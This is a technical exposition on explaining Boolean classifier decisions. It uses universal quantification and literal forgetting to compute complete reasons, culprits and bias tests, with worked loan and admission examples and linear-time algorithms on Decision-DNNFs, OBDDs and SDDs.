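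The loan example shows how the steps interact. Quantifying ¬h from Δ leaves i ∧ (¬d ∨ g), which the loan customer satisfies because she would be approved without her home. The same step drops the applicant {¬d, ¬g, h, ¬i}, who needs the home. Quantifying ¬i next keeps the customer only if she would still be a model with a low income. With a low income she would match the applicant just dropped, so this step drops her too. The result is false, because nobody gets the loan without a home or a high income.

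### Literal forgetting

Universal quantification strengthens a formula, and existential quantification weakens it. Existentially quantifying a variable X gives ∃X·φ = (φ|x) ∨ (φ|¬x). AI researchers call this *forgetting*, because it keeps every consequence of φ that does not depend on X and removes the rest. *Propositional Independence* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis, 2003) refined forgetting from variables to literals. A formula may depend on only one of a variable's two literals, and some tasks need information about only one of them. For example, a diagnosis program may only need to identify which components could be broken.

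*Literal forgetting* is defined by

∃ℓ·φ = (φ|ℓ) ∨ (¬ℓ ∧ (φ|¬ℓ)),

and gives the strongest consequence of φ that is independent of ℓ. Forgetting x in x ⇔ y leaves x ⇒ y, which is equivalent to ¬x ∨ y and so does not need the literal x.

Forgetting is the dual of universal quantification, so each can be expressed through the other with two negations: ∀ℓ·φ = ¬(∃ℓ·¬φ). Forgetting ℓ in ¬φ gives a formula that is independent of ℓ, so its negation is independent of ¬ℓ. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) credit Marquis with observing that literal forgetting can express the complete reason. Marquis and Darwiche published the version that uses universal quantification in 2021.

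Lang and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method can forget literals in arbitrary formulas unless the *polynomial hierarchy* (a sequence of ever larger problem classes built on NP) collapses, which most theorists doubt. By duality, the same holds for universal quantification. The definition of ∀ℓ·φ contains two conditioned copies of φ, so applying it directly to n characteristics in turn can make the formula about 2ⁿ times as long. Whether quantification is efficient therefore depends on how the formula is written.

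### The rule for CNFs

Quantifying ℓ in a CNF takes one pass, which deletes ¬ℓ from every clause. If a clause loses all its literals, it becomes false, and so does the whole formula.

The rule is correct because an assignment ω satisfies ∀ℓ·φ exactly when ω and ω[ℓ] both satisfy every clause of φ, so we can check each clause separately. If ω satisfies a clause through some literal other than ¬ℓ, making ℓ true leaves that literal true, so ω[ℓ] satisfies the clause too. If ω satisfies the clause only through ¬ℓ, then ω[ℓ] does not satisfy it, because a clause contains at most one literal of each variable and so cannot also contain ℓ. Both assignments therefore satisfy a clause exactly when ω satisfies it with ¬ℓ removed.

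The rule makes it easy to compare literals with variables. Which applicants does the bank refuse, but not because they have never defaulted or because they own no home? That would be an odd question, so turn it around: whom does the bank refuse for reasons other than a default or ownership of a home? To answer it, we quantify ¬d and ¬h from

¬Δ = (d ∨ ¬i) ∧ (d ∨ ¬h) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬i),

which means deleting d and h. What remains is ¬h ∧ ¬i. The bank refuses these four kinds of applicant whether or not they have defaulted. Quantifying the variables D and H also deletes ¬d and ¬h, which empties the second clause and gives false. No refusal is independent of both features, because the bank lends to every homeowner with a clean record.

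The corresponding operation on a DNF, deleting every term that contains ¬ℓ, works if the DNF contains all the formula's prime implicants but can fail otherwise. For example, if the loan rule is written as (¬d ∧ h) ∨ (¬d ∧ i) ∨ (d ∧ g ∧ i), quantifying d this way leaves d ∧ g ∧ i. The correct answer is g ∧ i, which also covers people with a guarantor, a high income and a clean record. Deletion would have given this answer if the DNF had included the prime implicant g ∧ i.

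### The complete reason

The complete reason for the decision on an instance δ is ∀δ·Δ_δ, the result of universally quantifying all the characteristics of δ from the formula for its class. By the theorem on several literals, an instance β satisfies ∀δ·Δ_δ exactly when the characteristics it shares with δ are sufficient for the decision on δ. Such instances therefore get the same decision as δ because of the characteristics they share with it.

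The prime implicants of the complete reason are the culprits. Call the complete reason R. The proof has three steps.

1. *A subset γ of δ implies R if and only if it is sufficient.* If γ implies R, it implies Δ_δ, because R does. Conversely, if γ is sufficient, every instance β that contains γ shares at least γ with δ. What it shares is then sufficient, so β satisfies R.
2. *Every prime implicant τ of R is a subset of δ.* Take the instance β that contains τ and differs from δ on every feature that τ does not mention. It satisfies R, so the characteristics it shares with δ are sufficient. Those are exactly the characteristics in τ ∩ δ, so τ ∩ δ implies R by step 1. Since τ is prime, no proper subset of it implies R, so τ ∩ δ = τ.
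3. *The two collections are the same.* By step 2, the prime implicants of R are the minimal subsets of δ that imply R. By step 1, these are the minimal sufficient subsets of δ, which are the culprits.

Every formula is equivalent to the disjunction of its prime implicants, so R is equivalent to the disjunction of all the culprits. Darwiche and Hirth had defined the complete reason as this disjunction, which requires knowing the culprits first, whereas quantification computes it from the classifier. The operator also extends to features with more than two values, for which *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) adds a weaker formula implied by the complete reason.

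### Complete reasons for loans and admissions

The CNF rule computes ∀δ·Δ_δ in one pass, by deleting every literal that is not in δ. The loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i} got a positive decision, so we start from

Δ = (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ g) ∧ (¬d ∨ i).

The only literal here that does not describe her is g. Deleting it leaves (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d ∧ (¬d ∨ i), and the last clause follows from ¬d, so her complete reason is

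(h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d.

She got the loan because she never defaulted and has either a home or a high income. Multiplying out ¬d ∧ (h ∨ i) gives (¬d ∧ h) ∨ (¬d ∧ i), whose two terms are her culprits, {¬d, h} and {¬d, i}.

For the rejected applicant {d, ¬g, h, i}, we start from ¬Δ and delete ¬h and ¬i, which are false for her. The first two clauses shrink to d and the third shrinks to ¬g, so the complete reason is d ∧ ¬g. This formula has one prime implicant, so {d, ¬g} is the only culprit.

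Darwiche and Ji show that the prime implicates of the complete reason are the necessary reasons. In the customer's case, the clauses ¬d and h ∨ i match the necessary reasons {¬d} and {h, i}. After the CNF rule is applied, removing clauses that contain other clauses is enough to get the prime implicates, because no variable appears with both signs in the remaining clauses, so no two of them can combine to produce a new one.

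The college admission classifier has the CNF

Δ = (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w).

The three admitted applicants from the bias example have different complete reasons.

| applicant | instance | complete reason | number of culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | {e, ¬f, g, w, r} | r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) | 4 |
| Robin | {e, f, g, w, r} | (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (g ∨ w) | 5 |
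| April | {e, f, g, w, ¬r} | e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w) | 2 |

The bias in Scott's decision is easy to spot here because r is a clause on its own. Robin's complete reason has no single-literal clause, so she could change any single characteristic and still be admitted.

The rule requires a CNF for the class that the instance received, so explaining both kinds of decision requires a CNF for Δ and another for ¬Δ. One can be far longer than the other. In the example with 30 pairs of documents, Δ has a CNF with 30 clauses, but any CNF for ¬Δ has at least 2³⁰.

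### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Darwiche and Hirth describe the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision, which is different from a necessary and sufficient condition for the decision itself. The customer's complete reason, (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d, is sufficient for a loan but not necessary. For example, the applicant {d, g, ¬h, i} gets a loan despite an earlier default, thanks to a guarantor and a high income. In general, if an instance gets the same decision as δ but does not satisfy the complete reason for δ, none of that instance's culprits is a subset of δ.

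The word "necessary" refers to what happens if we change the condition and still want to explain this customer's loan:

- *Weakening it.* Any weaker condition that still guarantees a loan admits sets of characteristics that she does not have. Δ itself is such a condition, and it admits {g, i}, which had no part in her decision.
- *Strengthening it.* A stronger condition still guarantees a loan but leaves out something that could have triggered hers. For example, ¬d ∧ h leaves out {¬d, i}.

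Darwiche restates this without quantification. The complete reason is the weakest formula that δ satisfies, that implies Δ_δ, and that is built from the characteristics of δ using only "and" and "or". Without the restriction to the characteristics of δ, the weakest formula would be Δ_δ, and everyone with a loan would get the same explanation, that they meet the bank's conditions for a loan.

Because the complete reason contains no characteristic outside δ, an instance that satisfies it still does after becoming more like δ. The applicant {¬d, g, ¬h, i} satisfies the loan customer's complete reason and shares ¬d and i with her, so anyone else with ¬d and i also satisfies it. The classifier itself need not behave this way. Suppose Δ is x ⇔ y and δ is {x, y}. The instance {¬x, ¬y} is positive, but changing ¬x to x makes it more like δ and turns the decision negative.

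### Decisions on populations

Darwiche and Marquis call the group that a term describes a *population*. A classifier *decides* a population if it gives every member the same decision, so the bank decides {g, i} but not {d, ¬h}.

To explain a decision on a population, we universally quantify the population's characteristics as literals and the features it does not mention as variables. Members of the population differ on the unmentioned features, so neither value of such a feature can be part of the explanation. In a CNF, this again means deleting every literal that is not in the population.

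Take the population {¬e, ¬f, ¬r}, which the college rejects. The college's rejections have the CNF

¬Δ = (¬e ∨ f ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬w) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬w).

Deleting f, ¬g and ¬w leaves (¬e ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f) ∧ ¬r, which simplifies to (¬e ∨ ¬f) ∧ ¬r. Its prime implicants are the group's two culprits, given above, {¬e, ¬r} and {¬f, ¬r}. A member who also has poor grades and no work experience has these two culprits and three more, {¬e, ¬g}, {¬e, ¬w} and {¬g, ¬w, ¬r}. Those three include characteristics that other members of the group lack, so they explain this applicant's rejection but not the group's.

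If the classifier does not decide a population, the calculation returns false. For {d, ¬h}, deleting every literal except d and ¬h empties every clause of Δ and the third clause of ¬Δ, which is ¬g ∨ ¬i. Both results are therefore false, so no set of shared characteristics explains either decision.

### A formula for all biased decisions

Testing a decision for bias through its culprits deals with one instance at a time. Quantification can describe all the biased decisions at once. If X is a protected feature, ∀X·Δ describes the instances that are positive whatever the value of X. The positive decisions that depend on X are the rest:

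Δ ∧ ¬(∀X·Δ).

The negative ones are ¬Δ ∧ ¬(∀X·¬Δ). If there are several protected features, we quantify all of them.

Suppose the college must not take a rich hometown, R, into account. Deleting r from the CNF for Δ leaves e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), which describes the applicants it admits wherever they come from. The formula for biased admissions then simplifies to

r ∧ ((e ∧ ¬f) ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ w)).

Six of the 32 possible applicants satisfy it, half of the 12 the college admits. Four are repeat applicants who passed the exam, and two failed the exam but have good grades and work experience. For each of the six, the college rejects an applicant who differs only in hometown, so six rejections are also biased.

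Because the answer is a formula, we can query it further. Darwiche and Marquis ask whether an applicant could fail the exam and still be admitted because of their hometown. Conjoining the formula with ¬e gives ¬e ∧ g ∧ r ∧ w, so such applicants exist, and all of them have good grades and work experience.

Protected features must be quantified together, for the same reason that single flips are not enough. The college that admitted Bob, {¬e, g, m, r}, uses the formula g ∧ (e ∨ m ∨ r), where m stands for "male". Quantifying M alone leaves g ∧ (e ∨ r), and quantifying R alone leaves g ∧ (e ∨ m). Bob satisfies both, so his admission depends on neither feature by itself. Quantifying both leaves g ∧ e, which he does not satisfy, so he satisfies the formula for biased admissions, g ∧ ¬e ∧ (m ∨ r).

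## Circuits on which the quantification takes linear time

The CNF rule takes a single pass, but it needs a CNF for the class that the instance received, and that CNF can be enormous. This happens with the rejections of the office that wants one document from each of 30 pairs. Circuits avoid much of this growth because they store a repeated part only once. A decision diagram, which is a kind of circuit, represents the office's acceptances with 60 yes-or-no tests and its rejections with the same 60. Universal quantification also takes linear time on such circuits, but only after a small rewriting of their or-gates.

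### Three kinds of circuit

An *NNF circuit* (for "negation normal form") consists of and-gates and or-gates. Their inputs are literals, the constants true and false, or the outputs of other gates, so negation applies only to variables. One gate's output can feed several other gates, so a circuit need not repeat a subformula. The *size* of a circuit is its number of wires. CNFs and DNFs are NNF circuits with two layers of gates.

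The loan classifier has the circuit

Δ = (d ∧ g ∧ i) ∨ (¬d ∧ (h ∨ (¬h ∧ i))).

The left part deals with applicants who have defaulted. They need a guarantor and a high income. The right part deals with everyone else. Homeowners need nothing more, and the rest need a high income.

An and-gate is *decomposable* if its inputs share no variables. All three and-gates above are decomposable. For example, one of them joins ¬d with a part whose only variables are H and I. A circuit is a *DNNF* if all its and-gates are decomposable. Checking whether any assignment satisfies a DNNF takes one pass through the circuit, because we can satisfy the inputs of each and-gate separately.

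A circuit has the *decision property* if every or-gate has the form (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β), so that the value of a variable X determines whether α or β matters. In the loan circuit, the top or-gate decides on D and the lower one decides on H, with α equal to true. A circuit with decomposable and-gates and the decision property is a *Decision-DNNF*. Counting the instances it accepts is also easy, since no instance satisfies both inputs of an or-gate. The loan circuit accepts two instances through d ∧ g ∧ i (H is free), four through ¬d ∧ h (G and I are free) and two through ¬d ∧ ¬h ∧ i (G is free), for a total of eight, as in the table of loan decisions.

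An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD), which Randal Bryant introduced in 1986, resembles a flowchart. Each node tests one variable, and every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some. With the order D, G, H, I, the loan classifier needs four nodes:

- D: after a default, go to G; otherwise go to H.
- G: with a guarantor, go to I; otherwise refuse.
- H: with a home, grant; otherwise go to I.
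- I: with a high income, grant; otherwise refuse.

An OBDD can be turned into a Decision-DNNF in linear time by replacing each node with (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β), where x is the variable the node tests and α and β are the circuits for its two children. Decision-DNNFs are more flexible than OBDDs because they can test variables in different orders in different places and can split a problem into independent parts at an and-gate. Current compilers such as c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD output Decision-DNNFs, according to *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026).

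The order of the tests can greatly affect the size of an OBDD. For the office with 30 pairs of documents, an OBDD that tests the two documents of each pair one after the other needs 60 nodes. If it tests one document from every pair before any of their partners, it has to distinguish 2³⁰ possible sets of pairs still missing a document, so it needs more than a billion nodes.

A *sentential decision diagram* (SDD) branches on whole formulas instead of single variables. Its or-gates have the form (p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ sₙ), with decomposable and-gates. Every assignment makes exactly one of the formulas p₁, …, pₙ true, and the corresponding s then determines the output. The p's have the unfortunate name *primes*, although they have nothing to do with prime implicants, and the s's are called *subs*. For the loan classifier we can branch on the applicant's history and guarantor together:

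Δ = (¬d ∧ (h ∨ i)) ∨ ((d ∧ g) ∧ i) ∨ ((d ∧ ¬g) ∧ false).

Every OBDD is also an SDD, and some functions have SDDs exponentially smaller than any of their OBDDs. SDDs are much smaller than Decision-DNNFs for some functions and much larger for others.

### The obstacle at or-gates

By a rule of Darwiche and Marquis, the universal quantifier ∀ℓ turns the literal ¬ℓ into false and leaves every other literal and both constants unchanged. If we could pass the quantifier down through every gate, quantifying all the characteristics of an instance δ would only require replacing the literals that are absent from δ with false.

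The quantifier always distributes over and-gates, so ∀ℓ·(α ∧ β) = (∀ℓ·α) ∧ (∀ℓ·β). An assignment ω satisfies ∀ℓ·φ exactly when φ holds both in ω and in ω[ℓ], the assignment with ℓ made true. Both assignments satisfy α ∧ β exactly when both satisfy α and both satisfy β.

Or-gates are different, because ω may satisfy only α while ω[ℓ] satisfies only β. Then α ∨ β holds in both assignments, but neither α nor β holds in both. This cannot happen if one of the inputs, say β, does not mention the variable of ℓ, because β then has the same value in ω and ω[ℓ]. If α ∨ β holds in both assignments, either β is true in both or α is.

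In the loan circuit, the applicant {¬d, ¬g, ¬h, i} satisfies the lower or-gate, h ∨ (¬h ∧ i), through ¬h ∧ i, and would still satisfy it with a home, through h. The applicant therefore satisfies ∀h·(h ∨ (¬h ∧ i)), which equals h ∨ i. Passing the quantifier through the gate replaces ¬h with false and leaves only h, which this applicant does not satisfy.

The loss also affects the explanations. For the loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i}, setting the absent literals d, g, ¬h and ¬i to false in the original circuit leaves ¬d ∧ h, so the culprit {¬d, i} is missing.

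The same shortcut can also produce a set that is too large. The applicant {d, g, ¬h, i} gets a loan despite a default, and the only culprit is {g, i}. Setting the absent literals to false leaves d ∧ g ∧ i, which wrongly includes the default d in the reason for the loan. The shortcut always finds sufficient sets, because (∀ℓ·α) ∨ (∀ℓ·β) implies ∀ℓ·(α ∨ β), but these sets may not be minimal, and the shortcut may miss some culprits.

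Darwiche and Ji found a second case in which an or-gate is harmless, namely when each variable its inputs share occurs with only one sign. If the inputs contain only the literal ℓ, quantifying ℓ changes nothing. If they contain only ¬ℓ, making ℓ true can only make the inputs harder to satisfy, so quantifying ℓ amounts to setting ¬ℓ to false. In the loan circuit, I occurs in both inputs of the top or-gate but only as i, so sharing it is harmless. The or-gates of a Decision-DNNF fit neither case, because each has x in one input and ¬x in the other.

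### Rewriting the decision gates

Darwiche and Marquis get around the obstacle by replacing each fragment

(x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β) with (x ∨ β) ∧ (¬x ∨ α).

The fragment (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β) is equivalent to (¬x ∨ α) ∧ (x ∨ β), since both reduce to α when x is true and to β when x is false. The new fragment has the same number of gates, so rewriting the whole circuit takes linear time. The two sides of each new or-gate share no variables, because the original and-gates were decomposable and so neither α nor β contains X. The quantifier can therefore pass through every gate, and setting the literals absent from the instance to false gives the complete reason.

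In the loan circuit, the lower or-gate (h ∧ true) ∨ (¬h ∧ i) becomes (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬h ∨ true), which simplifies to h ∨ i. Rewriting the top gate as well gives

Δ = (d ∨ h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ (g ∧ i)).

For the loan customer, setting d and g to false leaves (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d, the same complete reason we got from the CNF rule. The rewriting does not depend on the instance, so we can do it once and reuse the result for every approved applicant.

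| applicant | absent literals set to false in the original circuit | absent literals set to false after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| {¬d, ¬g, h, i} | ¬d ∧ h | (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d |
| {d, g, ¬h, i} | d ∧ g ∧ i | g ∧ i |
| {¬d, g, h, i} | ¬d ∧ h | (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ (g ∧ i)) |

The applicant in the last row has three culprits, {¬d, h}, {¬d, i} and {g, i}, but the original circuit yields only one of them.

Setting both literals of a feature to false quantifies the feature itself. Doing this for D in the rewritten circuit gives (h ∨ i) ∧ g ∧ i, which simplifies to g ∧ i. This formula describes the applicants who get a loan whatever their history. The formula for all biased decisions needs this kind of quantification, so it can also be computed in linear time.

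### Consensus and filtering

Darwiche and Hirth had published an equivalent method in 2020, before anyone had defined universal quantification of literals. They add a third input, α ∧ β, to each decision gate, which gives

(x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β) ∨ (α ∧ β).

They call this step *consensus*, after Quine's operation on terms. The new input does not change the function, because the gate is already true whenever α ∧ β is true, whatever the value of X. They then *filter* the circuit by setting the literals absent from the instance to false. If the instance contains x, the middle input disappears and the gate becomes (x ∧ α) ∨ (α ∧ β), which is equivalent to α ∧ (x ∨ β). The rewriting method gives the same result, since setting ¬x to false in (x ∨ β) ∧ (¬x ∨ α) leaves (x ∨ β) ∧ α.

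A direct argument about sufficient sets shows why the method misses nothing. Let γ be a set of the instance's characteristics sufficient for the gate, and suppose the instance contains x.

- If γ contains x, the rest of γ must guarantee α, so γ implies x ∧ α.
- If γ does not contain x, it allows both values of X. It must then guarantee α in case x is true and β in case x is false, so γ implies α ∧ β.

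Filtering keeps both of these inputs. By the same argument at each gate, from the literals up, every sufficient subset of the instance still implies the filtered circuit. Conversely, filtering only replaces literals with false, which cannot make an NNF circuit true where it was false, so whatever implies the filtered circuit also implies the original. The minimal subsets of the instance that imply the filtered circuit are therefore exactly the culprits.

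For decision diagrams, Darwiche and Ji give a formula that skips the intermediate circuit. At a node that tests X, let ℓ be the instance's characteristic, let A be the complete reason computed for the branch that the instance takes, and let B be the result for the other branch. The node's complete reason is

A ∧ (ℓ ∨ B).

In words, the branch that the instance takes must lead to the decision, and either the characteristic ℓ keeps us on that branch or the other branch leads to the same decision. In the four-node diagram for the loan customer, node I gives i, node H gives h ∨ i, and node G gives false because she has no guarantor. Node D combines the results from H and G into (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ false), which simplifies to (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d.

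### The version for SDDs

The rewriting for SDDs replaces each fragment

(p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ sₙ) with (¬p₁ ∨ s₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬pₙ ∨ sₙ).

Every assignment makes exactly one prime true, say pⱼ. The other conjuncts of the new fragment are then true because their primes are false, and the remaining conjunct reduces to sⱼ, which is also the value of the original fragment. The rule for decision gates is the special case where the primes are x and ¬x.

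The new circuit needs the negations of the primes. Darwiche and Marquis build a negation for every gate from the bottom up, using De Morgan's laws. The negation of an and-gate is an or-gate over the negated inputs, and vice versa, so the circuit at most doubles in size. Negating a decomposable and-gate produces an or-gate whose inputs share no variables, so the negated primes create no new obstacles to quantification. The or-gate ¬pᵢ ∨ sᵢ creates none either, since a prime and its sub share no variables.

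Rewriting the loan classifier's SDD gives

(d ∨ h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ ¬g ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ g).

For the loan customer, we set d, g, ¬h and ¬i to false. This leaves (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ ¬g ∨ i) ∧ ¬d, where the middle clause is redundant, so the result is again (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d.

### Answering questions without listing the culprits

The circuit for the complete reason contains only characteristics of the instance, so no variable appears in it both positively and negated. The circuit is therefore *monotone*, meaning that making one of its literals true can turn the output from false to true but never the reverse. As a result, many questions about culprits can be answered by evaluating the circuit once, with some characteristics set to true and the rest to false.

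A set γ of characteristics is sufficient exactly when the circuit outputs true with γ set to true and everything else set to false. This is the least favourable case for γ, so if the output is true here, it is true whenever γ is set to true. The other tests build on this one. In the table, n is the circuit's size, m is the number of features, and O(n) means that the time grows at most in proportion to n.

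| question | test | time |
|---|---|---|
| Is γ sufficient? | Set γ to true and the rest to false. The answer is yes if the output is true. | O(n) |
| Does every culprit contain ℓ? | Set ℓ to false and the rest to true. The answer is yes if the output is false. | O(n) |
| Which characteristics belong to every culprit? | Repeat the previous test for each characteristic. | O(n · m) |
| Was the decision made because τ? | Check that τ is sufficient and that every culprit contains each member of τ. | O(n · \|τ\|) |
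| Is the decision biased? | Set unprotected characteristics to true and protected ones to false. The answer is yes if the output is false. | O(n) |

For the loan customer, setting ¬d to false in (h ∨ i) ∧ ¬d makes the output false, so every culprit contains her clean record. Setting h to false leaves the output true, so some culprit does not contain her home. For the refused applicant {d, ¬g, h, i}, the complete reason is d ∧ ¬g, which is true exactly when both literals are true, so the bank refused her because of the default and the missing guarantor.

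To check an "even if" statement, we compute the complete reason for the instance with the relevant characteristics flipped, then apply the "because" test to that reason. Darwiche and Hirth give the total time as O(n · |τ|), including the computation of the new circuit.

Darwiche and Hirth test for bias by replacing every unprotected literal with true and checking whether the resulting circuit is *valid*, meaning true for all values of the remaining features. One evaluation is enough because a monotone circuit is valid exactly when it outputs true with all its literals false. Setting r to false makes Scott's complete reason false, because r is one of its clauses, so his admission is biased. Bob's complete reason is g ∧ (m ∨ r). Setting only m or only r to false leaves it true, but setting both to false makes it false, so his admission is biased too.

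Looking for protected features in the circuit cannot replace the test. In Darwiche and Hirth's case study, the circuit for April's admission contains ¬r, although neither of her culprits contains it. This happens if, for example, the diagram tests R before the other features. April does not come from a rich hometown, so her complete reason has the form A ∧ (¬r ∨ B), where A comes from the branch for ordinary hometowns and B from the branch for rich ones. If the college would admit an applicant from an ordinary hometown, it would also admit the same applicant from a rich one, so A implies B, and ¬r makes no difference.

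The length of the shortest necessary reason is the smallest number of characteristics that we would have to change to overturn the decision. Darwiche and Ji compute it in one pass. A literal has value 1, the constant false has value 0, and the constant true has value infinity. An and-gate takes the smallest value among its inputs, since making one input false is enough. An or-gate takes the sum of its inputs' values, since all of them must become false. For the loan customer, h ∨ i has value 2 and ¬d has value 1, so the minimum is 1, because a default alone would lose her the loan.

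The sum is correct only if the inputs of the or-gate share no variables, because otherwise it could count the same change twice. Circuits from the rewriting method meet this condition, but those from consensus and filtering generally do not, since α appears in both inputs of (x ∧ α) ∨ (α ∧ β).

The complete reason is a monotone circuit but generally not a DNNF, because the inputs of an and-gate may share variables, as both parts of (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ (g ∧ i)) share I. Multiplying the counts of an and-gate's inputs can therefore give the wrong number of satisfying instances. We can still existentially quantify a feature by replacing its literals with true, which is correct in any monotone circuit. This can fail if we have universally quantified only some of the features, since the result may then be neither monotone nor decomposable. Darwiche and Marquis point out that a polynomial-time method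 for mixed sequences of universal and existential quantifiers would imply P = NP, even for OBDDs.

### Small circuits with many culprits

Suppose a classifier accepts an instance exactly when at least 10 of its 20 features are positive. If all 20 are positive, any 10 of them form a culprit, because 10 positive features guarantee acceptance and 9 do not. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 features, so the decision has that many culprits.

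An OBDD for this classifier needs only 110 nodes. It tests the features one by one and must keep track of how many were positive and how many were negative. It accepts at the tenth positive feature and refuses at the eleventh negative one, since 10 positives are then impossible. Until it decides, the positive count is between 0 and 9 and the negative count is between 0 and 10, which gives 10 × 11 = 110 combinations. Each combination needs its own node, whatever the order of the features.

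The complete reason is about as small. Let R(p, q) be the part of it for p positives and q negatives so far, and let x be the next feature. Darwiche and Ji's formula gives

R(p, q) = R(p + 1, q) ∧ (x ∨ R(p, q + 1)),

with R equal to true at 10 positives and to false at 11 negatives. Each node becomes one and-gate and one or-gate, so the circuit has at most 220 gates. One pass through them shows, for example, that overturning the decision takes 11 changes. Finding this from the culprits would mean looking for a smallest set that shares an element with all 184,756 of them.

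The number of culprits grows much faster than the size of the circuit. With 100 features and a threshold of 50, the OBDD has 50 × 51 = 2,550 nodes, and the all-positive instance has about 10²⁹ culprits. No algorithm could list them all in practice, but answering the questions in the table above still takes at most about 100 passes through a few thousand gates.

The saving depends on the instance as well as the classifier. If exactly 10 of the 20 features are positive, those 10 form the only culprit, while if 12 are positive there are 66 culprits.

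### Negative decisions

The methods so far explain a positive decision from a circuit for Δ. A negative decision requires quantifying from ¬Δ instead.

An OBDD is easy to negate, because swapping the two final outcomes "grant" and "refuse" gives an OBDD for ¬Δ with the same nodes. So 60 tests are enough for the office's rejections as well as its acceptances. SDDs also allow negation in linear time.

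Decision-DNNFs are harder to negate. Their or-gates are easy, since the negation of (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β) is (x ∧ ¬α) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬β), which is again a decision on X. But negating an and-gate α ∧ β, which splits a problem into independent parts, gives ¬α ∨ ¬β, which is not a decision on any variable. One can instead convert the circuit into a *free* binary decision diagram, which may test variables in different orders on different paths, and then swap the outcomes. Paul Beame and colleagues showed in 2013 that this conversion increases the circuit's size at most *quasipolynomially*. Such growth, like n raised to the power log n, eventually exceeds any fixed power of n but stays far below exponential.

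Darwiche and Hirth therefore require one Decision-DNNF for Δ and another for ¬Δ, and Darwiche and Ji repeat this condition. It is stricter than necessary for computing complete reasons. By De Morgan's laws, we can negate any NNF circuit by swapping its and-gates with its or-gates and each literal with its negation. The result for a Decision-DNNF is not a Decision-DNNF, but each decomposable and-gate has become an or-gate whose inputs share no variables, and the quantifier passes through such gates without any rewriting. Negating the loan circuit this way gives

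¬Δ = (¬d ∨ ¬g ∨ ¬i) ∧ (d ∨ (¬h ∧ (h ∨ ¬i))).

For the refused applicant {d, ¬g, h, i}, setting ¬d, g, ¬h and ¬i to false correctly leaves ¬g ∧ d. The same conclusion follows from two results of Darwiche and Marquis, the duality ∀ℓ·¬Δ = ¬(∃ℓ·Δ) and their linear-time method for forgetting literals in a Decision-DNNF. One Decision-DNNF for Δ is therefore enough to explain both approvals (by rewriting) and refusals (by negation) in linear time.

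The calculation for refusals uses only decomposability, so it works on any DNNF for Δ. Approvals also need the decision property, or the similar property of SDDs, because decomposability alone is not enough unless P = NP. Suppose a polynomial-time method could turn any DNNF for Δ into a monotone circuit for the complete reason behind an approval. Every DNF is a DNNF, so given a DNF, we could pick an instance that satisfies one of its terms and compute the complete reason for it. The DNF is valid exactly when that complete reason is valid, since both mean that the empty set is sufficient, and checking a monotone circuit for validity takes one pass. We could then decide in polynomial time whether a DNF is valid, which is as hard as deciding whether a CNF is satisfiable, an NP-hard problem.

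If a DNNF lacks these properties, we could still treat approvals the way we treat refusals if we could negate it into another DNNF. Darwiche and Marquis (2002) showed in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* that this cannot be done in polynomial time for all DNNFs unless P = NP. The negation of a CNF is a DNF, which is already a DNNF. Negating that DNNF into another DNNF in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time satisfiability test for the original CNF.

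### Structured circuits and tree decision diagrams

Researchers have recently looked for circuits that are smaller than OBDDs but still easy to negate, and they commonly restrict DNNFs in two ways. A DNNF is *deterministic* if no assignment makes two inputs of the same or-gate true, and *structured* if all its and-gates split the variables according to one fixed tree. SDDs satisfy both conditions, as do many other circuits.

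*Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) settled a question open since 2008 by showing that a structured deterministic DNNF cannot always be converted in polynomial time into one for the negated function. For every n, there is a function with a structured deterministic DNNF of size n whose negation has no structured DNNF, deterministic or not, smaller than roughly n^(log n).

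The proof relies on counting *rectangles*. Given a balanced split of the variables, meaning two groups of comparable size, a rectangle is a set of assignments that combines every member of some collection of assignments to one group with every member of some collection of assignments to the other. If a function has a structured DNNF of size s, then for some balanced split its satisfying assignments are a union of at most s rectangles. Vinall-Smeeth starts from a function that Mika Göös and colleagues had constructed for a related problem. It has a fairly short DNF whose terms never overlap, which gives a small deterministic circuit, but for one particular split its negation needs far more rectangles. Vinall-Smeeth modifies the function so that the negation needs that many for every balanced split, so any structured DNNF for the negation must be large.

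Since SDDs allow polynomial-time negation, these functions cannot have small SDDs either. Structured deterministic DNNFs are therefore sometimes smaller than SDDs, but they are not as easy to negate. A small circuit of this type is enough to explain refusals, but explaining approvals requires a circuit for the negation, and there may be no small structured one.

Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A canonical generalization of OBDD*, propose a type at the other end of the range, the *tree decision diagram* (TDD). An OBDD tests the features along a line, whereas a TDD arranges them as the leaves of a tree and works upwards. At each point of the tree, it sorts the combinations of feature values below that point into non-overlapping groups. A combination's group at one point depends only on its groups at the two points beneath. For the classifier with 20 features, a group could consist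 of all combinations with the same number of positive features, so each point would only have to add two numbers.

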